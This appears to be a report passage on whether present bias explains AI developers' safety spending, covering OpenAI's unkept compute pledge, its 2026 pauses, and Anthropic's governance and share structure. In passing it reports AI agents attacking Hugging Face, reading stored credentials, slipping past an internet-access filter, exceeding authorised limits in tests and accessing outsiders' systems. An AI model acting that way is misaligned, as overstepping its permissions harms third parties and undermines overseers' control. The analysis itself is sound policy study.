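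The result doesn't clearly support present bias, because DiTraglia and colleagues' measure of it did not predict who chose the monthly payments. They suspect overconfidence, since people who are sure they will repay see no use for a scheme that helps them do so. The 11 percent take-up is low but not unusual. Average take-up was 22 percent across 14 studies of commitments with penalties, a list they take from Carrera and colleagues. They also cite Sadoff and colleagues, who found that the people with the most inconsistent preferences were the least likely to want commitment. However, borrowers in an American study of payday loans predicted their future borrowing well and valued an incentive to avoid it.

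Strong present bias therefore seems more likely to make a developer promise voluntary action than ask for a law. Executives may still support a law because they expect *other* companies to break their promises. Ericson and Laibson report that participants in a study by Fedyk predicted other people's procrastination much more accurately than their own. A chief executive with the same blind spot would trust his own company to keep its promises but want other companies inspected.

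People sometimes turn down a commitment because they want to be able to change their minds. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) asked why people who say they value privacy give away their data for so little in return. If the cause were temptation, they should want to commit in advance, but if it were uncertainty about what companies would do with the data, they should want flexibility. In an online experiment that offered both, flexibility was more popular than commitment. A developer that doesn't know which safety methods will work might delay spending for a similar reason, and it would dislike a rule that fixed its budget years ahead.

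### Companies that only look biased

Companies have ways to limit present bias that individuals lack. Laibson points out that firms use deadlines, progress reports and supervisors to get work out of employees who would otherwise put it off, although few employees ask for this. A fixed budget and a due date for results help a safety team in the same way. But these tools restrain staff more than they restrain the executives who can move the date.

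Several ordinary business pressures produce the same choices as present bias. A chief executive with no present bias might have a 40 percent chance of losing her job this year, but be secure in it after that if she stays. She cares only about what happens while she is in charge. Safety work that costs 10 now and yields 15 next year is worth 0.6 × 15 − 10, or −1, to her, so she refuses. The same work scheduled for next year is worth 0.6 × (15 − 10), or 3, so she accepts.

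These numbers are the same as the biased manager's. But if this manager keeps her job, she will carry out the plan next year, because she will then value the benefit at the full 15. She therefore has no reason to commit herself in advance. Ericson and Laibson make the same point about any risk that a reward might disappear before it arrives. A constant risk looks like ordinary impatience, and a risk of unknown size can look like present bias, but neither creates a wish for commitment.

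An executive who expects to leave soon may also support a levy because her successor will have to pay it. Bisin and colleagues describe older theories of government debt with a similar logic, in which voters are consistent over time but a group that may soon lose power borrows and leaves its successors to repay.

A coming funding round can have much the same effect. If a developer is short of cash and would have to sell shares cheaply to pay for safety work, work priced at 10 might cost it 16, more than the benefit of 15. After the round, the work costs 10 and the developer goes ahead. Anthropic's delay came soon after its first public share sale, which fits this explanation, though the timing may be a coincidence.

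Fear of being overtaken is different because it doesn't go away after a year. A developer that refuses to slow down today for fear of its rivals will refuse next year too, unless a rule also binds those rivals (first row of the table). A temporary fear, such as fear of a rival's launch next month, would be more like a funding round because it would pass.

Even a company that binds only itself may be trying to influence its rivals. Ericson and Laibson distinguish the wish to restrain oneself from strategic commitment, as when a general burns the bridge behind her to show the enemy that her army will not retreat. A firm in the AGI race can likewise make a small promise to slow down as a strategic move. A self-imposed limit is better evidence of a self-control problem if the company keeps it secret, since a promise no one else knows about can't influence them.

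The studies of present bias measured students, savers, borrowers and people doing small paid tasks, so we can't assume their estimates of β apply to AI executives. The available evidence on developers is what they have promised and done. Anthropic accepted its six-week delay and its outside evaluators straight away, which counts against a strong bias at that company, at least for burdens of that size. Its own waiting period is shorter than the one it wants in law. Present bias could explain the gap, because the law would come later, but so could the fact that the law would also bind its rivals.

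A promise with a date can provide more evidence of present bias. If a developer commits to safety spending in advance and then falls short when the time comes, and no new rival, cash shortage or change of leadership explains it, present bias is a serious possibility. OpenAI made this kind of promise when it pledged a fifth of its computing power to safety work.

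## OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research team that would look for ways to make a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, do what people intend. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, wrote that OpenAI had no way to control such a system and that one could arrive within the decade. They hoped to solve the main technical problems in four years by building an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then running it on a vast amount of compute. OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

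Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team, and people who knew its work said that it had never received anything close to that amount.

### A fifth of what?

The pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023. If OpenAI's capacity grows quickly, it can keep the promise while safety's share of its compute falls every year. Many readers missed this limit. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", and five senators later asked about "20 percent of its computing resources" in the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024).

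The team didn't know what the promise meant, according to a source quoted in Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). It could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

The table shows how much these readings differ. Its numbers are invented and are based on OpenAI having a computing capacity of 100 units in the first year, which then doubles every year.

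| Year | All compute | A fifth of all compute | 20% of first-year capacity, each year | 5% of first-year capacity, each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 200 | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 400 | 80 | 20 | 5 |
| 4 | 800 | 160 | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 1,500 | 300 | 80 | 20 |

A fifth of all compute is 300 units. The two readings based on 2023 capacity give 80 and 20 units, or about 5 percent and 1 percent of all the compute OpenAI would use. Faster growth would widen the gap. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so an amount equal to 20 percent of capacity at the start would equal 5 percent a year later.

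Growth also gives the company a reason to wait. In the example, 80 units would take four fifths of the first year's compute but only a tenth of the fourth year's. A manager with no present bias might therefore leave most of the work until the end, even though early safety research has advantages.

### What the team received

OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between reviews. About six sources told Kahn that the Superalignment team's regular budget was far below the promised share and that the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for more. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

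Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then reassigned the team's roughly 25 remaining members. It did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

Kahn concluded that OpenAI never fulfilled its commitment. His sources show that the team was short of compute, but more than three of the four years remained, so OpenAI could still have kept the literal promise by spending heavily near the end. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of an investigation by *The New Yorker*, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent of compute. If that means 1 to 2 percent of the 2023 amount each year, the team received less than the 5 percent a year it would have received under an even split, but no less than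 under the version that left most of the compute to the fourth year.

In July 2024 the senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage safety research was getting. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). The next day Sam Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024).

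OpenAI had some basis for denying that the compute belonged to one team, since Sutskever and Leike had written in 2023 that they expected many teams to contribute. But Altman also widened the purpose from aligning superintelligence to safety in general. The original announcement had described the new effort as an addition to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of models such as ChatGPT. Under Altman's version, the company could get closer to the 20 percent by counting that existing work, without giving researchers any more compute.

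### Why the pledge did not bind

OpenAI made the promise in a blog post, with no penalty for breaking it and no outside party entitled to the compute. The senators could ask questions in their letter but could not force the company to spend anything. OpenAI also appears never to have published how much compute it had secured by July 2023, a schedule for using it, or a running total. Without those figures, nobody outside the company could show that it had fallen behind.

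The executives who ran research and products controlled compute at OpenAI. Kahn's sources said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. The sources thought only Sutskever had enough influence to get the team more compute, and he stopped working at OpenAI after November 2023.

Former employees also had a financial reason not to reveal that OpenAI was breaking a promise. OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about this provision and that the company had never used it, but the threat could still have deterred employees who believed it.

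### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose board had a duty to put humanity's safety above the company's success, according to a *New Yorker* extract reproduced in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*. The nonprofit later controlled a for-profit company, and the board had the legal right to replace its chief executive. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour, but it could not sustain the decision when the staff rebelled. Altman returned, and Sutskever and several other directors left the board.

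In October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalisation, which turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, became a minority shareholder with unusual powers. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms on which the state agreed not to object:

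- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions and stop a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

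Disputes over these terms go to a California court, whereas the compute pledge had no outside enforcer. But none of the terms reserves compute for safety. The committee could force some safety spending by making a release conditional on expensive precautions. It would find it harder to force spending on long-term research into superintelligence, which may not be tied to any particular release.

The committee has used its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the recapitalisation, reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally asked for a delay twice. Kolter also said that its requests for more data had caused other delays and that the company had not resisted. However, the group found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have their own staff to help them oversee the company.

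The foundation and the company also share most of their directors. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, the foundation's board has 11 directors, and all but two also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher appointed in September 2026. The other nine have to oversee decisions they helped to make as company directors.

### The pauses of 2026

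In the summer of 2026 OpenAI accepted large costs that no law required. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns.

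A second reason for caution arose on 7 August, when OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary safety policy, required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

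Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the full cost. Experts told Forlini that the compute used to investigate the attack probably cost between 4 and 15 million dollars, but that excludes the delay and the engineers' time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it monitors. That percentage is relative to the monitored work, not all of OpenAI's compute, and its resemblance to the 2023 figure is a coincidence. But the monitoring would count as safety spending under Altman's 2024 version of the pledge.

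In September, OpenAI also paused most work in which its most capable models use tools, after an agent in training got past a filter on internet access, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI thus gave up, or at least postponed, the revenue from a product it had planned to sell within weeks.

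OpenAI said it had paused frontier RL training for now, without waiting for its rivals. Altman wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*. Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

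OpenAI acted on its Preparedness Framework but gave the Superalignment team very little, and legal force does not explain the difference. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI wrote a separate, weaker policy to comply with California's law on advanced AI, and that only the voluntary framework requires the company to stop development when a model reaches a critical level. Because the framework set that trigger, carrying on as before would have been a visible breach once OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra might have reached the critical level. There was never a point at which carrying on as before would have visibly breached the compute pledge.

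A trigger can start a pause without determining when the pause should end. OpenAI had planned to update the framework before any model became critical, because the existing version set no safeguards for that level. But it restarted its largest run and designated Astra as critical before publishing the update, so it was still writing the standards it used to judge its own precautions.

OpenAI has also scaled back one of Altman's newer promises. On 16 November it signed agreements with four research groups to work as outside evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but judges that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. This promise will at least be easier to check, because one of the groups, Apollo Research, will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove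 a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

### Explaining the difference

Competition could explain much of the contrast between the neglected team and the pauses. OpenAI planned to share the Superalignment team's results and help make other companies' models safe, so rivals would have gained from research that OpenAI paid for. The pauses protected OpenAI more directly. Its agents had taken control of some of its internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials, and Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police. OpenAI might therefore have neglected the research and still paid for the pauses even if its leaders and beliefs had never changed.

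OpenAI may have made the pledge partly to recruit researchers, since the announcement also invited them to apply for jobs. A promise of computing power helps to attract researchers, but the company has less to gain from keeping the promise once they have joined. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI's leaders reasoned this way.

Present bias also fits the history of the pledge. A distant commitment may have seemed worthwhile to OpenAI's leaders in July 2023, and they may then have put it off at each quarterly review for something more urgent. If so, they probably didn't foresee their own bias, since they set no schedule or penalty. The pauses fit this bias too, because stopping a model that might attack another company next week brings a benefit almost at once.

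The change of leadership in November 2023 complicates this explanation. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's problems worsened after Sutskever lost his influence, while another said that they had existed from the beginning. Both accounts could be true. If the problems did exist from the beginning, the change of leadership can't have caused the whole shortage, but the only evidence for this is one anonymous source.

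OpenAI's leaders may also have changed their minds about the research. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, put more weight on testing models in development than on theoretical work about future ones. If they had lost faith in the team's approach, they might reasonably have moved its compute elsewhere. But the company could have told the senators this, and instead it insisted that the pledge still stood. The evidence that leaders changed their minds is stronger for 2026, because OpenAI linked its pauses to particular incidents and test results.

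The public record counts against one simple version of the competitive explanation, that competition prevents any developer from slowing down alone. OpenAI paused some of its work while at least one close rival saw no need to slow down. But OpenAI continued some training and its work on customer products, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether it would pay for years of research that its competitors could use.

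Records of the quarterly reviews could better distinguish between the explanations. If executives kept planning a larger share for the team and then cut it when each quarter began, that would suggest present bias. Cuts that followed rivals' launches would point to competition, and a sharp drop after November 2023 would point to the change in who held power. It is simpler to check whether OpenAI kept its four-year pledge, which ends in July 2027. The company could publish how much compute it had secured when it made the pledge and how much it has since spent on aligning superintelligence.

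## Anthropic: who controls the safety budget

Anthropic has published an estimate of how much of its research compute goes to safety, whereas outsiders had to piece together the share used by OpenAI's Superalignment team from anonymous sources. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares to the public, also sets out who can elect its directors. The prospectus became public on 26 October 2026, and the shares began trading on 19 November.

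### Six percent of research computing

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week from 13 to 20 July went to safety work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers its estimates conservative and compute an imperfect measure, because some safety research depends more on people than on machines.

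Anthropic also gave a figure of 12 percent, but news reports disagree about what it measures. Mint, Business Today and Ghaffary describe it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research and development, in which AI systems do much of the work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-driven work's share of all research compute, which would not measure safety work. If the more common reading is right, safety gets a larger share of compute in AI-driven research than in other research. For example, if AI-driven work used a quarter of research compute and 12 percent of that went to safety, safety's share of the rest would have to be only 4 percent to give 6 percent overall. The 6 percent figure is more reliable because the reports agree on it.

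Even that figure leaves out the compute that serves customers. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Anthropic spent 8.95 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If all of that had gone to research, 6 percent would be about 540 million dollars, or 3 percent of revenue for those months. Safety compute probably cost much less, though salaries and delays would add to the cost of safety work.

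The prospectus gives no total for safety research. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which describes an earlier draft, reports that Anthropic calls the returns on its safety investments unclear. Safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers. Money seems the least scarce of the three, because Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

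Compute is harder to spare, but doubling safety's share might not slow the company much. Suppose 6 of every 100 units of research compute go to safety and 94 to capabilities. Doubling the safety share would leave 88 for capabilities. If progress were proportional to compute, a model that would have taken six months would take about twelve days longer. Anthropic delayed its next model by much more than that in November, by six weeks, although a permanent change in compute would slow every later model too. The number of researchers may be a tighter limit than compute. Anthropic moved about a hundred employees to safety projects in November, or about 2 percent of its staff, based on the headcount of 5,300 that thezvi takes from the prospectus.

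Safety can also cost revenue. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. The Tech Portal puts revenue for those months at 33.24 billion dollars, so these customers brought in between 1.7 and 2.3 billion. Anthropic keeps earning money from them while it investigates. Stricter enforcement would lose some of that revenue, but it would also free the compute these customers use, and not every violation is a safety problem.

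The draft prospectus describes building reliable and secure AI as "a collective responsibility" and predicts that "the market will reward it", according to Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*. Anthropic would have little need to ask for a law if the market rewarded safety enough. In the post that gave the compute figures, Anthropic wrote that it expects its measurements would shift if developers coordinated on the pace of progress, but it didn't say in which direction. The expected shift suggests that Anthropic's current spending depends partly on what its rivals do.

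### A pause that depends on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing dangerous capabilities, once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

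Suppose a company needs six months to make a model safe. With an eight-month lead over its closest rival, it can take the six months and still be first, but with a two-month lead it will fall four months behind. If every developer followed Anthropic's new policy, only the leader would have to pause, and in a close race nobody would. The promise to pause would therefore lapse when firms are under the most pressure to skimp on safety. The policy has some logic, because a pause by a company with little or no lead might do little good while its rivals carry on.

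The change fits competition between firms better than a wish to guard against present bias, which would have been a reason to keep the old pledge. But present bias could help explain why Anthropic made the promise in 2023, when the sacrifice it required was distant, and dropped it as that sacrifice came closer. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, so having rivals can't by itself explain the change, although competition may have intensified since.

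The new policy relies heavily on published plans and on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. METR (2026) reviewed the section of the February report on automating AI research and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and framing, among other problems. It also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. The report's conclusion could still be true, but METR could not force Anthropic to pause while gathering better evidence.

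Anthropic did suspend some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training in the summer, after four of its models accessed outsiders' real computer systems during tests of hacking ability. The test environment had internet access that it should not have had. One early model gained administrator access, collected credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic blamed the misconfigured environment and found no evidence that the models had deliberately evaded oversight or coordinated with each other. The training pause lasted several weeks, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Indian Express reports that Anthropic also delayed the start of training for an advanced model by more than a month to protect its technology from theft.

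The new policy allows pauses like these even where it doesn't require them. The pauses also clearly benefited Anthropic, since another break-in could lead to lawsuits. The longer delay announced in November may have cost Anthropic less than it would have cost a company that was behind. Shortly before that, in a reading of the prospectus, thezvi had judged that Anthropic clearly had the best model available and concluded that it would not slow down on its own. The November delay shows that he overstated this conclusion, at least for a pause of six weeks.

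### Five kinds of share

The new policy leaves more to the judgment of Anthropic's leaders, so it matters more who can appoint and remove them. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes five classes of shares, which separate voting rights from ownership.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Economic rights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters | No |
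| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
| A | Public investors, founders, employees and others | The other 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters | No |

The founders' majority lets them elect the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose, so public investors cannot choose any director without the founders' or the Trust's support. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them control it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Issuing more shares doesn't dilute its voting power. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the founders also own Class A shares that give each of them another 1.6 percent of the vote.

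None of these classes votes on the safety budget itself. Executives decide how to divide compute and staff, and the board oversees them. Among the founders, Tom Brown is chief compute officer, Jared Kaplan is chief science officer, and Christopher Olah leads interpretability research, a branch of safety research that studies how models work internally. The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team had to ask other executives for compute. Olah may have to do the same, but he also has one of the seven votes that control the Class F share.

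The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five independent trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic and with expertise across fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. They cannot dismiss Amodei or change the budget directly, but they can replace the four directors they elect. Those directors would form a majority that could appoint a new chief executive or order more safety spending. thezvi notes that the arrangements for one of the four seats are more complicated.

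It is less clear who can overrule the Trust. thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule it with the support of employees, who hold the Class E shares. An L.A. Times columnist, in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, says it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer devoted to safety and tried to correct the company's course.

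Anthropic, like OpenAI's for-profit arm, is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must weigh shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company, and the company's purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives them legal room to accept an expensive delay, but it doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get. OpenAI's agreement with California is stricter, requiring directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when they make safety decisions.

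### A six-month delay

Suppose Anthropic's safety researchers conclude that its next model needs another six months of work. The draft prospectus warned that the company needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about 17 billion dollars. If revenue would have grown 20 percent a quarter with the new model but stayed flat without it, the delay would cost about 11 billion dollars in revenue over six months. At the third quarter's growth rate of 47 percent, the delay would cost about 28 billion. Revenue could also fall during the delay, because about 80 percent of it in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage.

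Anthropic could afford a six-month delay, although it would still have to pay for its computing contracts. The Tech Portal reports commitments of 895.4 billion dollars, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with 69.8 billion due within twelve months. The share sale brought in about 79 billion dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and a private sale to other companies raised another 26 billion. With the cash it already had, Anthropic has about 237 billion, more than three times the commitments due in the first year. The contracts could even make safety research cheaper during the delay, because Anthropic must pay for much of the compute whether it uses it or not, and safety researchers could use machines that would otherwise have trained the new model.

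The delay would probably lower the share price too. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over 97 dollars on their first day, which values the company at about 1.3 trillion dollars. The table shows who would bear the loss if the delay reduced that value by a tenth, or 130 billion dollars.

| Who | Share of the loss | Power over the delay |
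|---|---|---|
| The seven founders | About $16bn | Several run the company, and together they elect three directors |
| The trustees | Nothing | Can replace four directors |
| Google and Amazon | More than $11bn each | No general vote through their Class N shares |
| All other shareholders | Up to about $90bn | Cannot outvote the founders |

The founders would bear about an eighth of the loss. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic's leaders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their equity, so much of the founders' share would fall on charities. If all seven keep that pledge, they would personally lose about 3 billion dollars.

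This could make the founders more willing than other shareholders to pay for safety that mostly benefits outsiders. But they would receive only a small part of the profit from moving faster, so their decision may depend more on other motives, such as wanting to be first or believing the world is safer with a careful company in the lead.

If the founders wanted the delay and a majority of the board agreed, public shareholders could sell their shares but could not stop it. But the four directors elected by the Trust could block it, and the founders' votes alone could not remove them, because that power belongs to the Trust. An arrangement meant to protect the company's mission could therefore also prevent an expensive safety measure.

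If the trustees wanted the delay but the founders didn't, the trustees would first have to persuade or replace the four directors. The directors would then have to order the delay and possibly replace executives who refused to carry it out. The model might launch before all this was done. The founders could also ask employees to help them overrule the Trust, if thezvi is right about that power.

Employees have no vote on the delay itself, but some would have a financial reason to oppose it. Most existing shareholders cannot sell all their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, although employees could sell up to 10 percent of theirs immediately. A six-month delay that began at the listing could lower the share price while they were waiting to sell the rest. An employee who needed the money soon might prefer the delay to start after she had sold, even if she thought it was worth the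 cost. The founders must wait up to a year to sell, so a temporary fall in the share price may matter less to them.

### Protection for safety, or a missing check

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Anthropic's insulation from shareholders makes it easier to resist business pressure. Eleven days later, the company announced its six-week delay. Investors who disliked the delay could not replace the board with one that would train the next model sooner.

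This protection doesn't seem to have deterred investors. The Straits Times quotes a warning in the filing that the company's decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", but investors still bought the shares, and the price rose on the first day. They may have believed that safety would eventually make the company money, or that the founders would rarely put it ahead of profit.

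Some of the protection will remain after the founders leave. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) explains that once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has ended, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. An investor who won every contested election would then need more than a year to replace all the directors open to a shareholder vote. Even if someone outside the Trust gained control of the Class T share, the directors would have to follow the company's public-benefit rules.

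But insulation from shareholders protects the founders' choices whether or not they favour safety. If four of the seven decided to cut safety research to 2 percent of research compute, shareholders could do nothing. The L.A. Times column makes the same point about poor management in general. It also argues that commercial interests gradually overcame Google's early motto, "Don't be evil". Commercial interests could likewise weaken good intentions written into a prospectus.

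Shareholders sometimes want more safety than management does. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August to pay up to 18 billion dollars to resolve concerns about children's safety. For years, Meta had resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise the problem at its annual meetings. If Meta had listened to them earlier, it might have saved money and prevented harm. Activists at Anthropic would face the same obstacle, because they could not outvote the founders.

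The Trust is therefore the main check inside the company, but critics doubt it is strong enough. thezvi considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critique from before the listing, describes the Trust and the board as weak, opaque and open to influence from investors. It adds that at least one director appointed by the Trust had no visible focus on threats to humanity's survival. The founders may also influence who joins the board. Because the Trust elects a majority of the directors, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, and co-founder Daniela Amodei sits on the committee.

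Anthropic's record so far can't settle the argument because the Class F share is new. Founder LLC held no shares before the public offering. Anthropic was under an earlier structure when it dropped its pledge to pause and spent 6 percent of its research compute on safety, and private investors may have influenced both decisions. They have less influence now, so if they were the main obstacle to safety spending, safety's share of research compute should rise.

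If it doesn't rise, the reason could be competition or the founders' own beliefs. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* describes Anthropic's view that AI must become more powerful to become safer. Someone who believes this may see capability research as partly safety spending and think 6 percent is enough. Changing the founders' legal powers would not change that belief.

The Class F share will expire about three years after the number of co-founders at the company falls below three. thezvi says the employees' Class E shares will expire at the same time, and the Trust will then run the company. Until then, if his reading is right, founders would need their staff's support to overrule the Trust.

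## Staff: letters, resignations, donations and votes

Most employees of AI companies have no vote on how much their employer spends on safety, but they can sign letters, resign, or donate some of their pay. Signing a letter takes little sacrifice, and the signers can ask for a rule that binds everyone, whereas an employee who resigns or donates bears the whole loss alone.

### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warn that companies may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort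 to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They don't call for a slowdown now or say who should pay.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a plain-text copy of the list from launch day, counted 1,134 signatories. Anthropic had 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, and the rest worked mostly at smaller companies. The total reached 1,224 a day later, according to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Willison later gave it as 1,324. Dario Amodei signed, along with several of Anthropic's other co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

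The share of staff who signed can be estimated only roughly, and only for Anthropic. Its 533 signatories on the first day were about 10 percent of the 5,300 staff in the company's prospectus. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) gave a headcount of more than 2,500 in August, which would put the share at up to 21 percent. The list includes recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers, so the whole staff is a reasonable comparison. At Google and Meta, most employees don't work on frontier AI, so the same calculation would mean little. Anthropic staff who didn't sign did not necessarily disagree, since some may not have heard of the letter on its first day.

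Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the most signatories, both endorsed the letter. In *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) quotes Anthropic as "glad to see broad agreement" and reports that OpenAI hopes to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta declined to comment. In its full statement, reproduced by thezvi, OpenAI places the need to slow down "at some point in the future".

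### What a signature cost

thezvi, who admires the letter, explains why so many people could sign it. It asks for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, avoids words such as "pause" and "shutdown", and does not spell out the worst dangers. People with very different views could therefore agree to it. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed without knowing what form the tools should take, and hoped that they would not become excessive.

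Few signatories at Anthropic or OpenAI had to defy their employer. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names. In an earlier letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked companies not to silence criticism about risk, and six signed anonymously, according to The Hill. That letter criticised the signatories' own employers, which may be why a larger share withheld their names, though 13 people are too few to prove it.

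The July letter is weak evidence of what staff would give up for safety. An employee with shares would lose money if the letter led to a slowdown that lowered the share price, but no single signature was likely to cause one. The letter also can't show that staff want more safety than their bosses do, because the bosses helped write it and signed it.

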